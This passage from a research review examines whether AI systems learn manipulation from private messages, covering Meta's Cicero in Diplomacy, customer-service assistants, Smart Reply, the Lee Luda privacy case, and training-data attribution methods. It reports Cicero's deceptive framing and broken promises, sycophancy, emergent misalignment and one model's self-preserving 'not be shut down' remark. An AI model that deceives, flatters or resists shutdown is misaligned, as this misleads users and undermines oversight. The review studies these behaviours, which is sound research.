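[*m*(private, reward) − *m*(private, no reward)] − [*m*(public, reward) − *m*(public, no reward)].

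A positive result would mean that the reward amplifies something the model learned from private text. The researchers should try several reward strengths, because a very strong reward could push both models close to 100% and hide the difference.

A company with an archive could do a much easier check before training anything. If its internal chats show which deadlines were false, it could compare the share of emails with false deadlines among those that led to a sale and those that didn't. If the two shares are equal, keeping only the successful emails won't make false deadlines more common in the training data.

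## Deployed systems that learned from private messages

Some systems that learned from private messages have been released to the public, and researchers, regulators and a court have described their behavior. Their releases are rough natural experiments, because nobody built equivalent systems from matched public text for comparison. Some of the systems wrote their own sentences and others picked stored ones, which also limits what their behavior can show about learning.

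### How Cicero learned from liars

Meta's Cicero plays Diplomacy, a game in which players negotiate privately. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, started with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters trained on internet text, then trained it further on private messages between players on the website webDiplomacy. The dataset contained 12,901,662 messages from 40,408 games, and they trained on all but 20,563 of the messages. In an earlier study, Diplomacy players marked about 5% of their own messages as lies. A model that only imitated the webDiplomacy messages would presumably lie about as often as the players did.

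Cicero combines imitation with planning. A planner chooses moves, and a dialogue model writes messages. The planner gives the dialogue model an "intent", which is the moves planned for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. If the intent is for Cicero to enter Bulgaria with the other player's help, the dialogue model might write "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

To learn this, the dialogue model needed an intent for every training message, but the players hadn't recorded theirs. Their later moves could serve as labels, except when a player lied. Suppose England promises to help France into Belgium and then attacks France. If the message were labeled with the attack, the model would learn to write friendly promises whenever it plans to attack.

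Bakhtin and colleagues therefore trained a separate intent model on a "truthful" subset of the games, which left out the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive. They rated each turn by how likely the player was to receive a message such as "you lied to me last turn" at the start of the next one. The intent model then labeled each message with the moves an honest sender would have been planning, so England's false promise would get the label "help France into Belgium". On a small test set, the labels matched the messages' content 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

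It would be easy to conclude that Cicero learned to talk from honest messages only, but the dialogue model trained on the lies too. What changed was the lesson it could draw from them. If *x* is the game and conversation so far, *y* the next message and *z* the intent it expresses, then

*P*(*y* | *x*) = Σ_z *P*(*z* | *x*) × *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*).

The first factor on the right is how often players express each plan, including plans they don't intend to follow, and most lies about moves come from this factor. The second factor is only how players word a given plan. Cicero kept the second factor and replaced the first with the moves it planned to make.

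A small comparison suggests that this worked. Diplomacy experts rated messages for 126 game situations without knowing which version of the model had written them. They found 93% of the messages consistent with the planned moves when the model was given intents, compared with 83% when it had information about the game but no intents. The remaining 7% and 17% include plain mistakes, so they aren't rates of lying.

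Cicero's honesty sometimes put it at a disadvantage, because it told players that it was about to attack them. Bakhtin and colleagues added a filter that estimated how each draft message would change the other players' behavior and dropped drafts that made Cicero's planned move less valuable. Cicero could then discuss something else without mentioning an attack, which isn't a lie but can be deceptive framing. Cicero also made a new plan every time it sent or received a message, so it could make a promise that matched its current plan and then break it by the end of the turn.

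Nobody controlled Cicero's pronouns in this way, and there a habit of the training messages came through. Among the pronouns Bakhtin and colleagues searched for, masculine ones made up 75% of the uses in the messages and feminine ones 1%. Cicero tended to overuse "he" and "him" for other players. (Public posts about board games might well have taught it the same thing.)

### Twenty-four games against suspicious people

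Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero's dialogue as largely honest and helpful. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) checked how Cicero treated people in 24 new games, each with two to four human players and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. The human players entered their planned moves before each round of negotiation, and marked both their own lies and the incoming messages they thought were lies.

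Software then extracted promises and suggestions from the messages and compared them with the final moves. A commitment counted as broken if the sender didn't make the promised move. Persuasion counted as successful if the recipient made a suggested move that they hadn't already planned.

| | Person to person | Cicero to person | Person to Cicero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a broken commitment | 1.5% | 0.76% | 1.2% |
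| Persuasion attempts that succeeded | 21.1% | 10.9% | 8.6% |
| Messages the recipient took for lies | 7.1% | 14.4% | Not applicable |

The first row gives shares of all messages, not of promises, so it doesn't show how often anyone kept their word. The software was also unreliable. Only about half of the messages it flagged contained a real broken commitment (a precision of 0.51), and it missed 29% of the real ones. It flagged 53 messages from Cicero to people and 35 between people. Cicero's apparent advantage therefore depends on the software making mistakes about equally often in both groups of messages.

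The detection method may have missed more deception by the humans than by Cicero. It could detect a broken promise about a particular move, but not the betrayal of a vague alliance or a deception built up over a long conversation. Cicero was badly equipped for either, because it considered only the current turn's moves when reasoning about dialogue and didn't model how a message might affect a relationship later. This limitation could also help explain why Cicero was less persuasive than the humans.

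People suspected Cicero's messages of being lies twice as often as each other's, but their suspicions are poor evidence of lying. Of the 162 messages from other people that players took for lies, the senders had marked only five as lies. Players also knew that a bot was in the game, and by the end they could usually tell which players were bots. Knowing this may have made them less willing to take Cicero's advice. They deliberately lied in about 5% of their messages to Cicero, compared with about 2% of their messages to each other.

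In Meta's own 40 games, the 82 opponents didn't know they were playing a bot, and none of their in-game messages suggested they had noticed. Cicero's average score was more than double theirs. In the follow-up, it won 20 of the 24 games.

Cicero seems to win so often at a game of negotiation mainly because it chooses good moves, not because it is good at manipulation. Wongkamjan and colleagues also had copies of Cicero play one another with different amounts of communication. With the best kind of communication, a player gained about 0.2 extra supply centers (the territories that count as points), and the true effect could have been zero. Playing as France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8.

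A system trained on millions of messages from a game of betrayal apparently broke its word less often than people did. The most likely reason is its design. The follow-up didn't include a version that only imitated the messages, so it can't show how much dishonesty the messages alone would have taught the system.

### Passing on the habits of good support agents

Customer-service software developers usually hope a model will learn good habits from experienced agents' conversations and help new agents use them, whereas Cicero's developers worked to keep a bad habit out of their model.

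*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents during the gradual introduction of an AI assistant built from customer-service conversations. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the best agents got slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. An early version of the study reported a 34% gain in speed for novice and low-skilled agents.

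We would expect roughly this pattern if the assistant had learned the best agents' practices, since novices have the most to gain from them and the best agents the least. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their evidence for this suggestive. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, interprets their evidence the same way and reports signs from Alibaba that AI can disrupt top agents' work.

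The same pattern could have other causes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the assistant also improved agents' English, and a model can learn good English from public text. A general chatbot with the product manual might also help novices most. To test these explanations, a company could give some agents the existing assistant and others one made from the same base model without the support conversations.

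The main results also measure the agents' performance, not the tactics in the assistant's suggestions. Customers' sentiment improved, so the agents probably weren't bullying them. That doesn't rule out deception, because a false reassurance can please a customer as much as a true one.

An assistant that can spread good practices can presumably spread bad ones too. If the five best sellers on a sales team of fifty invent deadlines, an assistant that learned mostly from them could suggest false deadlines to the other forty-five, including some who had never thought of lying. They could delete the suggestion, so the outcome would depend on the staff as well as the model. A study like this one could measure the spread by labeling the tactics in agents' messages before and after they start using the assistant.

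### Smart Reply and the trouble with "thanks hon!"

Google had a milder problem with tone when it built Smart Reply, which suggests short answers to emails. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016), in *Smart Reply*, trained a neural network on real emails and their replies to estimate how likely each possible reply was. The feature soon assisted with 10% of the replies people sent from the mobile version of Inbox by Gmail.

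A likely reply can be unsuitable. Kannan and colleagues mention "thanks hon!" as too familiar for many situations and "Leave me alone" as something Google wouldn't want to suggest. "I love you", which is suitable only between people who are close, was one of the most frequent messages in the data, and they used it, along with "thanks" and "sounds good", as a starting category when they sorted replies by meaning.

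Kannan and colleagues restricted the network to a prepared set of replies, because removing swear words and misspellings wouldn't have been enough when people can be offensive in ordinary vocabulary. To build the set, they anonymized a few million of the most frequent sentences and tried to keep only those of high quality. They also penalized replies that would fit almost any email, because the network favored bland ones like "Yes!".

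Google's engineers also corrected for agreeableness. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) describes a rule that if two of the suggested replies said yes, another had to say no, and vice versa. Without that rule, people could have seen three ways to accept an invitation and no way to decline it, which would have pushed them slightly toward accepting even though nobody intended to persuade them.

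The prepared set also protected privacy because it contained only the most frequent sentences. In a random sample of 10 million short replies, more than 40% appeared only once, and a set chosen by frequency leaves those out. A sentence with private details, such as "My biopsy is on Tuesday at St. Mary's", was unlikely to be included because very few people write it.

### Lee Luda repeated what people had written

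Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, also picked its replies from stored sentences. Its developer, Scatter Lab, launched it in December 2020, and it attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in less than a month, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. People soon complained of vulgar, racist, homophobic and ableist replies.

The messages came from users of two other Scatter Lab apps, Text At and Science of Love. People gave Science of Love their private chats from KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging app, and it analyzed the chats to offer dating advice. In January 2021, some of these users protested that their conversations had leaked, reportedly with real names and bank account numbers (Choi, *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?*). Scatter Lab replied that it had de-identified all the data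 it used for training.

South Korea's privacy regulator found otherwise. Scatter Lab had trained its model on about 9.4 billion KakaoTalk sentences from some 600,000 people without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses, according to Jo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. (Iruda is another spelling of the chatbot's name.)

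The investigation also established that Lee Luda replied by selecting one of about 100 million sentences by women in their twenties that Scatter Lab had stored in a database. Training affected which sentence it selected, but the words came from a real person's message. So when it gave a stranger a bank account number, it was almost certainly retrieving a stored message rather than reproducing text its model had memorized.

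Lee Luda's leaks are easier to fix than those from fine-tuned models that memorized text. Deleting a sentence from Lee Luda's database stops the chatbot from sending it again, whereas removing a memorized sentence from a model's weights is much harder. In the experiments with Enron addresses, deleting some people's data and retraining the model exposed other people's data.

The offensive replies came from the database too. A woman may have written one of those sentences as a joke to a boyfriend who knew what she meant, or while quoting someone she was angry with. The chatbot then sent it to a teenager without that context. This shows that private chats contain such sentences, but not that they are common. Even if only one in 10,000 of the database's 100 million sentences was offensive, it would still have contained 10,000 of them. Users may also have steered the conversation toward them.

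Smart Reply and Lee Luda both retrieved sentences that people had written privately. Google restricted Smart Reply to frequent sentences, while Scatter Lab stored 100 million sentences for Lee Luda, apparently with no similar rule. If Scatter Lab had kept only sentences that many different people had written, it would have excluded nearly every account number. Common insults would still have passed, which is why Google also needed a check on quality.

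Scatter Lab also exposed some data outside the chatbot. From October 2019 to January 2021, it kept 1,431 KakaoTalk sentences on the code-sharing site GitHub, alongside AI models. The sentences included 22 first names, 34 locations and details of people's relationships.

### The fine and the lawsuit

In April 2021, the regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, or about $92,900, for eight violations of South Korea's privacy law. The fine came to about 15 cents for each person whose messages the company used. Both apps' terms mentioned "new service development", but the regulator decided that people who logged in to get dating advice couldn't have expected their messages to be used in a chatbot. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the case as the regulator's first sanction of an AI company for indiscriminate processing of personal data.

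The users' own lawsuit took much longer. On June 12, 2025, the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled that Scatter Lab had failed to obtain clear, meaningful consent. The company argued that it had pseudonymized the data well enough and that training the chatbot counted as scientific research, which wouldn't have required consent. The court rejected both arguments, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*.

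Damages ranged from 100,000 to 400,000 won per person, or about $73 to $290. Scatter Lab had appealed by mid-July, as Lee (2025) reported in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*. Hogan Lovells lists the case as under appeal, and the higher court appears not to have published a decision.

### Tone came through more clearly than tactics

Private messages affected tone in three of these systems, but Smart Reply and Lee Luda picked from sentences that already had that tone. Cicero wrote its own messages, so its pronouns are better evidence of learning. They are a very mild example, though, and public text could have produced them.

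The evidence on tactics is weaker. The support assistant may have spread good agents' practices, and Cicero mostly didn't betray other players, though it had ample opportunity to learn how. None of the four cases shows a model learning manipulation from private messages. That is only slightly reassuring, because Cicero's design discouraged broken promises, and the other three systems weren't built to pursue their own goals against the reader.

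The worst case of leakage involved a database of replies. Current chatbots usually write their own sentences, so developers can't protect people just by deleting entries from such a database. They can still remove personal information before training, as webDiplomacy did before it gave Meta the Diplomacy messages. Its automated method missed nothing in 100 games that people had also redacted by hand.

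Cicero's way of handling lies might also work for sales email. A developer could label each email in an archive with the offer it describes, including any deadline, without knowing which deadlines were false. The model would learn to write emails from the terms it was given. When a salesperson later asked for a follow-up, the software would supply the real terms from the company's records, so the model would have no deadline to announce if the discount had no end date. The method would do much less about guilt trips, because it works by supplying facts, and it would also depend on the company wanting its emails to be true.

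## Tracing manipulative behavior back to training documents

Researchers use data attribution to estimate which training documents caused a model to do something, such as send a guilt-tripping reply. Observing a system such as Cicero isn't enough to tell which messages it learned a behavior from. If the estimates were reliable, a developer could check whether the documents behind a behavior were private emails or public novels.

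### Retraining without one document

The ideal method is leave-one-out retraining, which means training the model, measuring the behavior, then removing one document, training again and comparing. This takes far too much compute for a language model, because every document needs its own training run.

Retraining a model without one email to measure that email's effect can also mislead. If 500 emails contain the same guilt trip, removing one leaves 499, and the model barely changes. Each email then appears to have no effect, even if together they taught the tactic. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes this problem with groups and also that the result depends heavily on randomness in training. Two runs on identical text could easily differ by more than one email's effect.

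### A formula instead of a training run

Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out result from a single trained model. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, derive the estimate by asking what would happen if one document counted slightly more in training. The derivation uses these symbols:

- θ is the model's weights, and *N* is the number of training documents.
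- *L*(*z*) is the model's penalty for predicting document *z* badly.
- *f* is a measure of the behavior, such as the log-probability of a guilt-tripping reply.
- ε is the extra weight on document *z*.
- ∇ marks a gradient, the list of slopes that shows how fast a quantity changes as each weight changes.
- *H*, the Hessian, is the curvature of the average penalty, meaning how fast its slopes change as the weights move.

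At the end of ideal training, the average penalty is at its lowest point, so its slope is zero. The estimate then takes three steps.

1. Extra weight on *z* adds a slope of ε∇*L*(*z*), so the old weights are no longer the best ones.
2. As the weights shift by Δθ, the average penalty develops a slope of *H*Δθ. The weights settle where the two slopes cancel, so Δθ = −ε*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*).
3. The behavior changes by its own gradient times that shift. Dividing by ε gives the influence of *z*:

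influence = −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*).

Removing a document means setting ε to −1/*N*, so the predicted change from removal is the influence times −1/*N*. (Some papers flip the sign of the influence because they define it by removal.)

A toy model with one weight, θ, illustrates the formula. Four documents have target values of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the penalty for each is the squared distance between θ and its target. Training minimizes the total penalty by setting θ to the average target, 3. Suppose the model guilt-trips in 10θ percent of its replies, which is 30% after training.

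For the document at 6, the gradient of the penalty is 2 × (3 − 6) = −6. The curvature is 2, and the gradient of the behavior is 10. The influence is −10 × ½ × (−6) = 30, so removing the document should change the rate by 30 × (−¼) = −7.5 points. Actually retraining without it moves θ to 2, the average of the other three, and lowers the rate by 10 points to 20%. The estimate has the right sign but is too small. With 10,000 documents instead of four, this kind of error would almost disappear.

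Language models violate the assumptions more seriously. Developers rarely train them until the penalty stops falling, and the curvature can be negative or zero in some directions, where the formula fails. The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights also has 49 quintillion entries, which is too many to store, so researchers approximate it. The crudest approximation, gradient similarity, ignores curvature. K-FAC and its refinement EK-FAC keep a compressed version of the curvature for each layer.

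### Matching words, comparing activations and retraining on subsets

One method that avoids the formula is text matching, which ranks training documents by the words they share with the model's reply. It takes little compute, but it would give the same rank to an email that uses a guilt trip and an etiquette guide that quotes one to condemn it.

Representation-based methods compare the activations that a document and a reply produce, in the model itself or in a separate one. They can match a guilt trip in a reply to one in a document even when the wording differs. But similarity doesn't show that the document affected the reply, since two texts can resemble each other even if the model trained on neither.

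A third approach is to retrain the model on many random subsets of the documents and work out which documents were present when the behavior was strong. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) does this with less computation by learning small adjustments to a fixed model's activations that approximate the effect of training on each subset. The method assumes that the effects of documents simply add up.

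Dagli and colleagues tested seven methods or variants on pretrained models by correlating their predictions with the effects of actual retraining. STRIDE did best, but its highest correlation was only 0.18, where 1 is perfect. A developer who used these methods to blame one mailbox for a model's behavior would be relying on weak evidence.

They also tested whether a method can tell copied text from text that affected the model. They added math test problems to a model's training data, and the model memorized some of them. A representation-based method found 90% of the copies of the memorized problems and 94% of the copies of the others. It therefore found duplicates about equally well whether or not the model had learned anything from them.

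### Documents with the property, or something that comes with it

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues ran the most direct test of influence functions in pretraining. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and trained one small model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had that property. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences must have mattered for those questions, so a good method should give these sentences high scores.

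One property was the use of words like "anymore" in negative sentences. In the largest model, removing such sentences cut accuracy from 86% to 54%. Guessing would give 50%. Sindlinger and colleagues then ranked sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version of a test sentence than the incorrect one, and checked the top ten.

For phrases like "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten had the property. The best method reached about half for "anymore" and similar words, and only 30% for reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself". A simple word search scored 100% on reflexives, presumably because looking for "himself" is enough.

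For grammar, most of the other high-scoring sentences were related to the property in some way. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, can help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Facts were harder to trace. For facts such as Paris being the capital of France, only 19% of the top ten Wikipedia sentences under K-FAC mentioned both places, and 66% mentioned just one.

So a document can score high because it contains the property itself, something that helps the model learn it, or something that merely accompanies it. For facts, the reason was usually one of the last two. Guilt-tripping is probably more like a fact than a reflexive, because it has no fixed wording and comes with names, favors and apologies that also appear in kind messages.

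Sindlinger and colleagues also found that about 22% of the top sentences for facts had no proper verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to a common adjustment that stops documents with very large gradients from dominating, but also raises the weight of a single mention in a very short text. Slack messages are often that short, so the adjustment could make a chat archive look more influential than it was.

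The models were small, with at most 5.6 billion training tokens, and each was trained once. Larger models may give cleaner results, since earlier research suggests that influence functions find more abstract similarities as models grow.

### Twelve methods that disagree

The weaknesses of individual attribution methods would matter less if different methods agreed. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, a separate model's representations of the text, or word overlap. They fine-tuned seven models on five datasets each and used every method to score 1,000 documents per model.

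Methods from different families mostly ranked documents differently. Schoenegger and Roth tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Random guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between word overlap and the separate models' representations.

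Reading the top documents suggested some reasons. Word matching often selected documents for shared boilerplate, such as a prompt template that appeared in thousands of examples. Other methods grouped documents by the kind of reply, sometimes oddly putting refusals of dangerous requests with statements about when a model's training data ends.

This study measured agreement, not accuracy, so it can't show which family is right. But Schoenegger and Roth point out that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method gives the answer they want. A company that wanted to argue that its purchased emails weren't to blame would have 12 chances to find a favorable ranking.

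### Attributing a trait instead of a reply

A single guilt-tripping reply also contains a product name, a greeting and perhaps a refund policy, and ordinary influence functions look for documents that made all of it more likely. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, address this by replacing the reply with a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait. If **v** is the direction and *a* is the model's activations on a test prompt, the behavior becomes

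*f* = **v** · *a*,

and the rest of the influence formula stays much the same. The direction can come from the kind of persona vector that researchers use for steering.

In one example, a model fine-tuned on bad opinions answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, with asides about identity checks and free speech. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to themes such as legal terms, tax relief and restaurants, while Concept Influence traced it to themes such as oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, mostly in the bad half of the training data.

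Kowal and colleagues then tested the rankings by retraining models on four datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or math mistakes, depending on the dataset. Removing the highest-scoring examples made the retrained models less "evil" according to an automated judge, and Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could make a model more "evil" than training on the full dataset.

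A much faster version skips the gradients and takes the product of **v** and the activations for each training document. (Goel and colleagues scored conversations this way in *Privacy Collapse*.) It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with about 20 minutes for Concept Influence. It worked well when the bad examples resembled the test questions but sometimes failed completely on the math mistakes, whose connection to evil is far less obvious. It may also fail on an email with a false deadline, because nothing in the email looks wrong.

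The lower-compute version did best on a set of real conversations written by volunteers. Training on the full set raised a model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the filter rated safest gave a score of 0.8, with no loss in the model's ability to follow instructions.

Someone could build a direction for guilt-tripping and apply Concept Influence to a mailbox. The result would depend on the examples used to build the direction. If they all came from sales emails, the direction might partly represent selling, and the method would then attribute guilt-tripping to sales emails because they involve selling.

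### When removing the top documents changes nothing

The emergent misalignment datasets are easy cases because half of each one is bad, and that half causes the problem. Rosser and Lee showed how much this matters in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026). They first mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model.

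| Method of choosing what to remove | Bad examples found | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence | 71% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Classifier trained on activations | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 97% | 0.0% |

A language model that simply read the examples did best, and influence functions barely beat chance. Rosser and Lee then applied the same methods to everyday habits that a 7-billion-parameter model showed after fine-tuning on 25,000 ordinary examples. One habit was telling upset users that their feelings are valid, and this test is probably the closest anyone has come to tracing an emotional tactic.

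Only about 0.2% of the examples contained that kind of phrase. Yet removing the 10% of examples ranked highest by any of the methods didn't make the model use such phrases less. Most of the other habits also persisted, except for refusing harmful requests. Many of the habits appeared even when the model trained only on coding problems, though it validated feelings less in that case.

Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned several assistant-like characters before fine-tuning, and that almost any fine-tuning on assistant replies brings them out. Filtering reduced the feelings habit somewhat more when they started from an earlier copy of the model, which had seen less assistant-like text. If guilt-tripping works the same way, a support archive could trigger it without containing any guilt trips, and ranking the archive's messages would not reveal the cause.

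In September 2026, Luo and colleagues used influence functions to find the fine-tuning examples that most affected whether a model admits that a question has no answer. In four models, they compared deleting these examples, doubling their weight and rewriting their replies, changing 2.5% of the data each time. Deletion and extra weight had weak, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the replies could make the models either more or less likely to admit that a question has no answer, and it was more effective on the chosen examples than on random ones.

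The same contrast appeared when they traced refusals of harmful requests. On one test, the original model scored 0.79. Deleting the examples that supposedly taught refusal lowered the score only to 0.78, while rewriting them as clear refusals raised it to 0.88. Rewriting random examples gave 0.80. However, the rewritten examples also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

Influence functions can find documents that are good places to teach a model something new, even when those documents didn't teach it the old behavior. For a model trained on a mailbox, this lends some support to replacing guilt-tripping replies with honest ones instead of deleting them. But writing an honest reply requires knowing the facts, such as the real terms when the original gave a false deadline.

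Whole documents may also be the wrong unit for tracing behavior. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) describes an earlier attempt to trace toxic output in a small model. Dropping the 10% of documents with the most influence cut toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half cut it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The influence scores did not separate toxic passages from common words and stray terms in harmless documents. When the researchers instead penalized particular clusters of words, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. A guilt trip is often one sentence in a long, otherwise polite email, so reducing guilt-tripping may also require penalizing clusters of words rather than dropping whole documents.

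### What researchers have traced sycophancy to

Researchers have traced sycophancy more thoroughly than any other behavior related to manipulation. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured it at each training stage of three open models. Before preference training, the fine-tuned models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. The researchers then scored the training data against a sycophancy direction, and for all three models the four highest-scoring datasets were fine-tuning datasets.

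This can be consistent with the evidence that rewards make models sycophantic. Much of the fine-tuning data came from larger models that had already gone through preference training, so their replies could have passed on what they had learned from rewards. In one of the three models, the largest rise in agreement with users' opinions came from the final stage of reinforcement learning.

The high-scoring datasets tended to contain invented personas, named people such as "Mr. Johnson", and cheerful words such as "glad" and "pleased". All of these are common in business email. An archive could score high for sycophancy because people write "Hi Dana, so glad we spoke", whether or not anyone in it flatters a customer. Yang and colleagues say that the scores don't prove causation, and they didn't retrain a model without the datasets.

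Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tracked 30 lines of models across 741 checkpoints. They gave each model a prewritten verdict on a moral question and had the user disagree. One model was more likely to abandon the verdict after disagreement than after a neutral remark, and the difference in probability rose from 0.24 to 0.59 soon after developers added text containing instructions and answers to its training data. This links sycophancy to a stage of training and a broad mixture of data, not to a particular kind of document such as email.

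There are only isolated examples of tracing deception to training documents. Dagli and colleagues asked a model to justify an AI lying, and its answer was that the lie protected privacy. Their method traced this answer to journalism about sentient AI and policy writing on data rights. It also traced another model's statement that it would "not be shut down" to advice for federal contractors during a government shutdown, which looks like a match on the word "shutdown". They do not report retraining the models without those documents.

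No published attribution of persuasion, sycophancy or deception appears to separate private sources from public ones.

### Tracing one guilt trip

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on equal amounts of company email, short stories and advice-forum posts. A customer asks to cancel a subscription, and the model replies, "I'll cancel it today. Maya gave up her weekend to set this up for you, so she'll be crushed." The developer wants to know where in the training data this guilt-tripping came from.

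One reply is too little to go on, so the developer collects 200 guilt-tripping replies and writes a plain version of each. Here it could be: "I'll cancel it today. Maya set this up for you, so she'll send you your files." The behavior to trace is

*f* = log *P*(guilt-tripping reply) − log *P*(plain reply),

averaged over the 200 pairs. Both versions mention Maya and the cancellation, so much of the influence of those details cancels out, as in Sindlinger and colleagues' comparison of correct and incorrect sentences.

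Suppose the emails receive 60% of the total positive influence, the forum posts 25% and the stories 15%. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The score could be misleading in several ways, so the emails may not be the main cause of the manipulative behavior.

Tracing may point to emails simply because they share a format with the model's guilt-tripping replies: both are short messages to a named person. A story may contain a much better guilt trip but resemble the replies less, because the guilt trip sits between paragraphs of description. The developer can test this by deleting only the guilt-tripping sentences from the emails and retraining. If the model guilt-trips as often as before, it probably learned how to write a message from the emails and learned guilt-tripping elsewhere. Deleting the sentences is a cleaner test than rewriting them, because rewritten sentences would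 also teach the model what to do instead. The developer should also retrain on a copy of the emails with the same number of ordinary sentences deleted, in case any deletion has an effect.

The high score may reflect the emails' topic, since the archive contains hundreds of emails about cancellations and the forum posts are mostly about families. To check this, the developer trains one copy of the model without 300 cancellation emails that contain guilt trips, and another without 300 that don't contain any. If guilt-tripping falls equally in both, the topic explains the high score. Testing the models on something unrelated, such as declining a dinner invitation, would show whether the emails taught a tactic or only a way to answer cancellations.

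One manager's guilt trip might appear eleven times in the training data because ten replies quote it. Adding up the scores counts it eleven times, while removing a single copy hardly changes the model. The developer should retrain the model twice, first with one copy of each message and then with no copies of that guilt trip.

Similar guilt trips can also appear in more than one source. The developer therefore has to remove sources in combination, filling each gap with the same amount of neutral text. The results might look like this:

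| Training sources | Replies with a guilt trip |
|---|---|
| Emails, forum posts and stories | 8% |
| Without emails | 7% |
| Without forum posts | 7% |
| Without emails or forum posts | 2% |

Removing either the emails or the forum posts lowers the rate by one point, but removing both lowers it by six, because the model can learn the tactic from either source when the other is missing. Any method that assumes the effects add up would underestimate the combined effect, and a developer who tested only the emails and declared them harmless would be wrong.

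The developer also needs a copy trained on neutral text alone. If that copy also guilt-trips 2% of the time, that part of the behavior probably came from pretraining or from fine-tuning in general. Rosser and Lee suspect the same about validating feelings. Three sources give eight combinations, including none, so five runs of each would make 40. That is feasible for fine-tuning a small model but not for pretraining a large one.

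Even if the emails turn out to be the cause, comparing them with public text would require another round of training. That round would replace the emails with public messages about the same product, such as the company's replies to complaints on social media.
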